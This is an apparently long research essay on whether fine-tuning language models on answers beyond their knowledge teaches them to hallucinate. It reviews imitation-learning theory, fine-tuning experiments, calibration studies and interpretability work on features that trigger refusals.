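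This game was designed to make the safe choice hard to find. "I don't know" is only three words, and a pretrained model has seen it many times, so a language model should find abstention far more easily, unless imitation has made it too rare for reinforcement learning to sample often enough to reinforce.

The trouble comes from copying the expert's choices. The learner could do much better by copying the expert's estimates of how much each choice is worth. *Learning to Gather Information via Imitation* (2016) describes a robot that learns from a "clairvoyant" expert with a full map of the world. The robot learns the expert's estimate of each action's value and takes the action with the highest average value over all the maps that might be true. The paper calls this imagined decision-maker a "hallucinating oracle". *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) makes the connection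 to guessing more explicit by describing the robot as sampling a possible world from its beliefs.

In Poisoned Doors, the robot's rule would give the locked door a value of 1 and every other door an average of −2/3, so the robot would choose the locked door. But a written answer contains no such estimates. It shows that the demonstrator wrote "Faro" without showing how bad it would have been to write that if the answer were "Porto".

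### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Policy averaging explains why a model guesses confidently. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different mechanism, which explains what can happen after the guess. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

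In these records, the box the expert opens always contains the prize. A model trained only on these records can therefore learn that once the expert has chosen a box, the prize is certain to be in it. This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knows.

When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 1/2, as expected from policy averaging. But it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, just as it treated the expert's. If it picks box 1, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

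The two calculations differ in a single term. Let θ be the position of the prize and a the chosen box. Treating the choice as evidence gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

which is 1 for the chosen box, because the expert chooses a box only when the prize is there. If the model made the choice without knowing θ, then the choice contains no information about θ, and the term P(a | θ) has no place in the calculation:

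$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The "do" notation comes from the study of cause and effect. It marks an action as something the model did rather than something it observed. The model should still learn from what happens after it opens the box, but not from the fact that it opened it.

A language model that writes a paragraph about a painter is in a similar position. Suppose it guesses a birthplace and writes "He was born in Faro." In its training data, people who wrote such a sentence usually knew it to be true. The model predicts the next sentence from text that now includes its own guess, so it predicts with near certainty that the painter grew up in the Algarve, the region around Faro. It may go on to describe the effect of the southern coast on his work. Each sentence fits the one before, but the whole story is false for 80% of the painters it places in Faro. This looks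 much like the type of hallucination Schulman describes in which a model continues its own earlier mistake.

Unlike policy averaging, self-delusion harms the model's calibration. When the model first chooses a town, its probabilities are right and only its tone is wrong. Once it has treated its own "Faro" as evidence, it gives the Algarve a probability close to 1, when the right figure is still 0.2. Researchers who test calibration on text written by people could miss this error, because the same inference is correct when a knowledgeable person wrote the earlier words.

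The remedies are also different. A model that correctly treated its words as its own actions would remain unsure after writing "Faro", so it could go on to express doubt or correct itself. But that correction would not have stopped it from writing "Faro" in the first place. Ortega and colleagues show that even the corrected model chooses its actions by drawing a possible state of the world from its beliefs and doing what the expert would do there, which is the procedure in Gao's footnote. Such guessing can be a good way to learn when the model gets feedback on its actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. In two of the three runs they print, a model that took its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. The corrected model kept exploring and mostly played the best machine by the end of each run. But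 a chat assistant that invents a birth town in a single answer usually gets no feedback before the user reads it.

Both mechanisms require the demonstrator to act on information the model doesn't have. If the question reveals the painter's birth town, the model doesn't have to guess and has no false evidence to build on. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have little effect when the model's observations are informative enough.

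Ortega and colleagues also explain why ordinary supervised fine-tuning can't easily teach the corrected behavior. In their training method, the model acts, the expert shows what they would have done at that point, and training continues from the model's action, so the model sees how experts respond to mistakes like its own. A fixed set of written answers can't provide this, because every answer continues from the demonstrator's own earlier words. If the model writes "Faro" where the demonstrator wrote "Porto", the rest of the demonstration no longer fits. The researchers call learning the corrected behavior from fixed recordings an open problem and argue that more recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

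### From an ideal learner to a real one

The proof of policy averaging assumes a learner with unlimited examples and the ability to represent any pattern in them. Real training usually provides only one answer per question. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that models trained on a single sampled answer for each input tend to have narrower probability distributions than their teacher. A real imitator might therefore put more than 0.5 on Porto, which would make both its probabilities and its tone overconfident.

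Some distillation methods replace the usual loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Dai and colleagues show that the ideal learner then overstates the probability of the most common answer, giving about 0.82 to an answer with a frequency of 0.7. Their formula would turn the painter model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into roughly 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

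The proof also assumes the gap in information stays the same. A real network can close the gap for a particular painter by memorizing the answer, and we can't work out from the algebra how often this happens.

The proof also doesn't compare the model before and after fine-tuning. It shows that imitating a better-informed demonstrator fails to teach a model when to express doubt, but not that the model expressed doubt at the right times beforehand. As Gao pointed out, pretraining is imitation too, so the pretrained model may already guess. To show that fine-tuning makes hallucination worse, researchers have to measure hallucination before and after.

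Dai and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about pictures. The teacher saw an enlarged view of the detail that mattered, and the student, which started as the same model, saw only the whole picture. The researchers tested students trained with four published methods that use a teacher's word-by-word probabilities. The original model agreed with 35% of false claims about pictures, and the students did so 14 to 28 percentage points more often. When the researchers covered up the relevant detail, the original model declined to answer 74% of the time, and the students declined 25 to 45.5 percentage points less often.

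The students also agreed with true claims more often, by 14 to 24 points, so most of the change was a greater tendency to say yes. This fits policy averaging, since a student that can't see the detail can't treat true and false claims differently. In another test, the researchers asked whether certain objects were in a picture but supplied no picture. The original models said yes at most 2.8% of the time, and the students between 32% and 93% of the time. The proof doesn't cover questions without pictures, because the students' training didn't include any, so the habit of answering had spread beyond the situations in which they learned it.

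*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved mathematics problems, either unaided or with the full solution in view. It used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" about 180 times per answer when unaided, and about 9 times with the solution in view. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct unaided answers and another on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, the original model scored 54.8%. The copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0%, and the other scored 20.2%.

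All 1,600 training answers were correct, so errors in the data can't explain the difference. But the answers written with the solution in view were much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so the copy of the model trained on them may have done worse partly because it learned to do less working. The measured errors were also on mathematics problems, which a model can often solve by working for longer, whereas it can't work out where an obscure painter was born.

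In both experiments the teacher had an advantage on almost every training example, but ordinary fine-tuning data mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. A few thousand such examples are consistent with several habits, from naming a town whenever someone asks for one to just answering in full sentences. An ideal learner with unlimited data would copy the demonstrator's average behavior on every kind of question. With so few examples, what the model learns depends on which habit it picks up most easily.

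## Do experiments show that answers beyond a model's knowledge make it hallucinate?

Fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know might teach it to guess, or it might just teach it the answers. Readers of Goldberg's post pointed out that if training adjusts every weight in the network, it may add the new facts to what the model knows.

If the objection is right, the model should learn new facts easily, and learning them shouldn't make its answers to other questions worse.

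### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) updated every weight of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, so the objection fully applies to their experiment. They used short questions made from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

They first tested what the model already knew by asking it each question ten times, with a different set of four worked examples in the prompt each time. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and then drew 16 more at random, for a total of 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions by the results.

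| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, random draws sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
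| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then built fine-tuning sets of about 6,100 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts from 0% to 100%. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training questions, so memorizing a training answer couldn't help on the test.

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on questions outside the training data peaked after 5 to 10 passes through that data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes, it could reproduce every answer in the training set.

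If the researchers stopped training at the peak, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them made little difference. After 50 passes, test accuracy had fallen by as much as 14 percentage points, with larger drops when more of the examples were Unknown. Models trained for just as long without the Unknown examples lost very little accuracy, so long training alone didn't cause the drop.

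A simple formula fits most of these results:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the size of the training set, and the other two terms count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known half and nothing else. When the model has learned the Unknown half as well, the formula gives 36.4%, slightly worse than if it had learned no examples.

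The damage is clearest on HighlyKnown questions, which the model had always answered correctly before. After training on Unknown facts alone, it got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions right at its peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained on HighlyKnown facts stayed above 98% throughout. So the objection is wrong on both points, because the model learned new facts slowly and, once it had learned them, did worse on facts it had known before.

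This is fairly good evidence for premise 3, at least for training of ordinary length. The model learned the task well before it learned the facts. It also learned more than the format of an answer, since training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%). Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to make better use of facts it partly knew.

For premise 4, Gekhman and colleagues tested seven kinds of question that were missing from the training data. Learning Unknown answers to questions such as where a place is located made the model up to 6 points worse at questions such as who founded a company. They conclude that the model had probably learned to produce answers with no basis in what it knows.

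That fits Schulman's argument, but the timing fits less well. Schulman says the model learns to guess because it lacks the fact, but in this experiment the harm came after the model had memorized the fact, which is the case Goldberg called harmless.

Gekhman and colleagues count a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. They acknowledge in a footnote that the model may have forgotten the fact, or may still have it and make something up anyway. They don't try to separate the two. Bluffing about things the model never knew doesn't affect their results, because those answers would be wrong either way.

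The researchers found that the new answers caused the damage, not the unfamiliar questions. When they replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model attempted was 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 passes.

### What a model falls back on when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at bluffing directly. They reasoned that a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by finding one guess that suits all of them:

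$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here s_i is the answer attached to training question i, and P is a single set of probabilities that the model uses for every unfamiliar question. Under supervised fine-tuning, the best P gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. This is policy averaging for a learner that gets nothing useful from the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would use these same probabilities for new questions it couldn't answer.

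One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. For the first copy, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, they were half B and half C. On familiar new questions, both copies favored the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy drifted toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second toward half B and half C.

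A second test used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. One copy of the model was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Another copy was trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often instead.

The useful control was a copy of the model trained on "I don't know" just as often, but with those answers assigned to random questions. It abstained about as often on questions it probably knew as on questions it probably didn't, like the demonstrator whose forgetting was unrelated to the model's own gaps.

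These results support premise 4 more directly than accuracy scores can. The training sets attached different answers to certain examples, and the models' answers to new questions differed in the same way. The TriviaQA result held for Mistral 7B, and Kang and colleagues found a similar fallback under reinforcement learning, where the reward determines which guess is best when the model doesn't know the answer.

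They also trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The reader who raised the objection about updating all the weights had wondered whether LoRA would behave differently. Unfamiliar examples shaped the model's behavior under both LoRA and full training, though the two studies measured different things.

The multiple-choice experiment was set up to make the effect visible. Half of the training examples were unfamiliar, meaning that the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. This cutoff was generous, because it included many questions the model would usually get right. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions.

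A bigger limitation is that the experiment compares fine-tuned models with each other. It shows that fine-tuning can determine what a model does when it lacks an answer, but not that the pretrained model did anything better. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was by prompting the pretrained model for 12 answers and counting the wrong ones, so the pretrained model was already guessing when they asked it to answer.

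### Guessing or forgetting?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on open models and reached a different conclusion about the cause. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it reliably got right and 8,000 it never got right. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% accuracy on other facts it had answered correctly before training, then lost about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points. On facts they had answered correctly only some of the time, the larger models lost 18 to 19 points.

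They also controlled which parts of the small model could change. A language model's attention layers move information between words. Its feed-forward layers process each word separately and are thought to hold much of its factual knowledge.

| Weights updated | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
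| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, trained on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

The commenters on Goldberg's post were right that full training can teach a model new facts, but in this experiment the model lost old facts when it learned new ones. Training that added almost no facts did little damage, even though half of the examples had answers the model didn't know.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested Schulman's explanation against two others, including that the model runs out of room for new facts. They reasoned that if the problem is a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman proposed, it shouldn't matter what the unknown facts are about. They invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names were recombined from real cities, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were city-like names with one or two pieces replaced by code, and others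 were entirely random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in every case. With 10,000 of them, the damage to the model's answers about real facts depended on how closely the invented names resembled real cities in its internal representations.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
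| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined city names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented facts, the city-like names caused a 39-point drop, while the random codes caused a drop of no more than 4 points. That also counts against the idea that the model runs out of room.

Their explanation treats the model's knowledge as an associative memory, in which similar things share storage. Each place has an internal representation k, and each possible answer has a direction u. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the model's score for answer y to the question about Milan by

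$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where η is the size of the training step and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The first product is the push toward "Greece". The second is the overlap between the two places, which decides how much of the push reaches Milan. One such step does little, but thousands of them can push a wrong country past Italy.

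This is strong evidence that the lost accuracy comes largely from interference between similar facts. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's claim, because the model could already answer all the test questions. A model that had learned to make up answers about unknown places could have passed this test easily. The model might also have learned to guess only about things that look like codes, which questions about names like Milan would not reveal.

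Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs that hallucination is closer to a habit. They made up 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They then used further pretraining to teach the model the facts about 2,000 of them, so they knew what it had been taught without having to estimate it. They used half of these people for training questions and the other half for testing.

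When they fine-tuned the model on questions about one attribute, such as university, using only people absent from its earlier training data, its accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by more than half. It also did somewhat worse on the other attributes and on real-world questions. They trained for three passes through the data, which is typical, so severe damage doesn't always require the very long training in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

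Dang and colleagues also found that after training on unknown people, the model attended less to the person's name just before it answered. This makes sense, since an unknown person's name doesn't help to predict where they studied. But a model that neglects the name has only the rest of the question to base its answer on, so the answer becomes something like Kang and colleagues' blind guess. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to what it had been, the damage shrank on the affected attribute and on real-world questions.

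In another experiment, they trained the model only on unknown facts, then on a small batch of known ones. When that batch equaled 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy also recovered on attributes that the batch didn't cover. That is hard to explain if the model had permanently lost those facts, so at least some of its errors must come from failing to use knowledge it still has.

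How far the habit spreads seems to depend more on a question's wording than on its meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, then tested it on variants of those tasks. Performance dropped by 18.8% on variants with similar wording and the same meaning, by 16.6% on those with similar wording and a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on those with different wording and the same meaning. So premise 4 holds, but a habit learned from one style of question may not carry over fully to another.

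I would not treat interference and guessing as rivals, since

 a single training run can cause both. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can weaken the link between Milan and Italy, while thousands of questions about strangers teach the model to pay less attention to names.

### Small models trained on ChatGPT's answers

Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more. A month later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported a test of such models. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT.

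Crowd workers first rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then ran Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The models trained on broad conversations got fewer answers right than before but sounded much more confident. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the original LLaMA's outputs. After training on 20 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, the figure was 99%, and it stayed at about that level with more data. Other features of ChatGPT's style took longer to learn. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitators did too 50% of the time after 20 million tokens and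 81% after 150 million. The imitators picked up ChatGPT's tone early without gaining its knowledge, much as premise 3 would suggest.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between conversational training data and benchmarks that require a different kind of answer. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to write paragraphs can score lower even if it has lost no knowledge.

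The last row of the table also counts against the simple version of Schulman's prediction. Those answers came from ChatGPT too, and some must have contained facts that LLaMA lacked, yet training on them raised the scores. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that the number of passes through the data may explain this. Gudibande and colleagues made only one, which may have been enough for the models to learn how to use what they knew but not enough to memorize much that was new.

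The scores also count only right answers, so a wrong answer and an abstention score the same. The researchers didn't sort the training answers by whether LLaMA knew them. They cite Schulman's warning about training a model to guess in their discussion, but their experiments don't isolate that effect.

Lin and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of answers beyond a model's knowledge. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin's team fine-tuned a model on answers written either by a pretrained model or by a version of it that could consult documents. Training on the answers written with documents produced the less factual model, even though those answers should have contained fewer mistakes.

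Kaplan and colleagues ran a newer test on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples and checked its accuracy on separate facts during training. Accuracy started at 82.0% and finished at 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any of their runs. When they updated only the attention layers, it finished at 86.0%. The net loss from ordinary training was small, but it came from the kind of data developers use for distillation.

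These studies and the experiments in which a teacher saw an enlarged picture or a worked solution suggest that the prediction about tone is right. Whether the prediction about accuracy holds depends on how long the training lasts, what the questions look like and how the test counts an abstention.

### When the missing information is visible

Researchers usually have to estimate a language model's knowledge, but in table-to-text generation they can check which facts the system was given. The system receives a short table of facts, such as a restaurant's name, type of food and price range, and turns it into a sentence or two. If the person who wrote a training example added that the restaurant welcomes children, which isn't in the table, the system learns to state something it can't determine from its input.

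Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser studied this in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019), using a well-known collection of restaurant descriptions by crowd workers, each paired with a table. Many of the descriptions didn't match their tables, so the researchers corrected each table to list what its description actually said. Training on the corrected data reduced the systems' content errors by up to 97%, and they wrote just as fluently.

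That is the remedy that policy averaging suggests. The demonstrator's words stayed the same, and the learner got to see the information behind them.

The 97% covers other errors as well as hallucination. The mismatches ran in both directions, and the most common error was leaving out a fact, not inventing one. The systems were also small networks built for this one task, with no large store of facts from pretraining. The experiment shows that a gap between what the writer knew and the information the system is given can cause errors, and that closing the gap can remove most of them, but it can't show how a chatbot behaves when the gap is in what it learned from pretraining.

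### Do small shares of unknown facts matter?

In most of these experiments, much of the training data was new to the model, and every example asked for a fact. A developer's instruction data also includes poems, computer code and summaries, and many of the facts in it will be familiar to the model. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately used only factual questions, because other material could have introduced new facts that they couldn't control.

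In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the claims in a real dataset was beyond a model's knowledge. They split the answers from 3,468 English conversations written by volunteers into individual claims and tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on each one. The model consistently recalled 79% of the claims that required knowledge, so about a fifth were beyond it. A larger model would presumably have recalled more.

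They then removed the unknown claims, trained the model on what was left and had it write biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims in these biographies, compared with 36.0% when the model was trained on the original data. But the model also declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 before, and the number of supported claims fell by half. The improvement can't all come from removing the unknown claims, because the researchers' procedure could replace a training answer with a refusal when too little of it was left, so the model had also seen direct examples of declining.

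A cruder filter, which cut claims that the pretrained model gave a low probability, allows a cleaner comparison. The resulting model refused only 3 biographies and made almost as many supported claims as before (5,043 versus 5,061), while the supported share rose to 45.1%, so it made about a third fewer unsupported claims. Becker and colleagues also report the same effect when they varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data. So a fifth is enough to make a difference, at least for a small model and a small dataset.

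Keeping training answers close to the model's knowledge doesn't always help. When the researchers used answers written by the pretrained model, the supported share was 34.0%, slightly lower than with the human answers. The pretrained model's answers contained its mistakes.

How the unknown facts are distributed may matter as much as how many there are. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training data, accuracy declined gradually at first, then steeply once unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, so that all the training data about that attribute was new to the model, even the smallest amounts of unknown facts did severe damage. This suggests that a dataset in which 2% of the facts are unknown could be worse than one with 10%, if the 2% includes all of the dataset's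 facts about, for example, drug doses.

Nobody has settled whether this happens with the much larger training mixtures that AI companies use. Becker and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on Tülu 3, a large public instruction dataset. The model refused one of 500 requests for biographies, and 34.4% of its claims were supported. That looks like the habit Schulman described, but they didn't also train it on a version of Tülu 3 without the facts the model didn't know, so the cause could be something else.

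Stopping early may not help much in such a mixture either. Gekhman and colleagues could stop training when accuracy on one kind of question peaked, but they point out that different tasks may have different best stopping points. By the time a model has learned to write code, it may have gone through the factual questions so many times that its accuracy on them has started to fall.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the model was more honest before fine-tuning, because most of them measure facts it lost or compare one fine-tuned model with another. Imitation could have taught a model to ignore its uncertainty only if the pretrained model had some usable sense of that uncertainty.

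## Does a language model know when it does not know?

Schulman thought a language model mostly knows when it does not know something, except at the edge of its knowledge. On the Talk RL podcast, he added that a model can learn that it cannot know some things, such as current events.

He based his argument on next-word training, which rewards calibration on single words. He left open whether the calibration extends to whole answers, but thought that models "definitely have the information" for it. He therefore didn't think that getting a model to express uncertainty roughly as well as a person does was an insurmountable problem.

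### From single words to whole answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, took up the question Schulman left open. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then compared this confidence with how often that group's answer was right.

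Confidence and accuracy were reliably close for pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and nobody had trained them to be calibrated in this way.

The explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its top answer on each of a large set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as one, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673. Pretraining should make such a simple improvement.

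But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. The prediction doesn't have to identify the right answer. This is easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a long calculation, because the result depends on steps the model hasn't worked through yet. As this would suggest, Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration, even in pretrained models. So Schulman's inference from words to answers is sound for short factual questions, but weaker for models that reason at length before they reply.

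The result also doesn't show that a model can use this information to decide whether to answer.

### Can a model predict its own mistakes?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from a question alone, how often they would answer it correctly. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters. They drew 30 answers from the model for each TriviaQA question and used the share that was right as the training target. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two thirds.

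They evaluated the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
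| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model could predict its success on trivia well, and with training it could do so on other tasks too. But training on trivia alone helped only a little with predicting success on stories, code and word problems. On new kinds of task, its predictions were also poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. This matters for the proposed cure because users will ask many kinds of question that nobody scored during training.

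A model could predict its own success well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. So part of what the models learned was about themselves, but much of it was probably about which questions are hard in general.

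In a simpler test, the researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The largest model had been well calibrated when it only had to compare the given options, but with this change its accuracy and calibration both fell, and it chose "none of the above" too rarely. Judging that every available answer is wrong is close to what a model has to do before it abstains.

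In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal activity shows if it knows the answer to a question. They asked five fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including chat versions of Llama 2, questions based on Wikipedia. They drew five answers to each question from each model and graded them automatically. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity at the last word of the question, before the model had written anything. In most setups, the best probes distinguished known questions from unknown ones with over 85% accuracy.

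In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model knew the answers to 60 and guessed at the other 40. A probe might classify both kinds of question with 85% accuracy. If the model abstained whenever that probe classed a question as unknown, it would guess at only 6 questions, but it would also withhold 9 answers it knew.

These models made things up even though they had a signal of when they did not know the answer. Liang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often requires a reasonable-looking answer to every factual question, so models never learn to use that signal. Their explanation is close to that of Schulman, whom they cite.

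The 85% is inflated, though, because the probe experiment used only questions on which all five answers were right or all five were wrong. It left out questions with mixed results, which are at the edge of the model's knowledge. A reward model that Liang and colleagues later trained to rank answers gives some idea of how much harder these are. The version built on the larger Llama 2 model was right 85% of the time for known questions, 85% for unknown ones and 60% for mixed ones.

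Newer evidence suggests that the signal is weaker and more fragmented. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions with right and wrong answers and calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for the two. They then scored new answers by how far the model's internal states lay in that direction. On separate question-and-answer pairs, this score had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer.

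In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a direction learned from school science questions also worked for similar factual subjects, but it failed on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The directions for different kinds of task were mostly close to perpendicular, so the models had no single internal marker for "correct".

Even the modest advantage over ordinary probabilities may not hold. The paper is now listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests its conclusion has changed. If so, a small model's probabilities may be the better guide to whether it knows something.

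### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

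The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

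The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused nearly every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals became much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

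They had found these features using the pretrained model, before any chat training. This is the best evidence here for premise 5, because it suggests that pretraining built a signal for unfamiliar names and chat training then connected it to refusing. Google's fine-tuning data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals.

The unknown-name feature also reduced how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name. Dang and colleagues saw a similar drop in attention after fine-tuning on unknown people, so their training may have led models to treat familiar names as unfamiliar. Nobody has tested that connection directly.

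The result is limited because the researchers had to push the features by about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also had little influence on what the model reported about itself. When asked "Are you sure you know" followed by an unknown name, Gemma leaned toward yes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, has a related mechanism that seems to work in the opposite direction. The model refuses by default, because features that favor "I can't answer" become active whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it responds with an apology that it has no record of him. If researchers artificially strengthen the features for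 known answers, the model names a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku names a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Karpathy's name partly activates the known-name features, which weaken the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible title. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, it replies that it can't name one.

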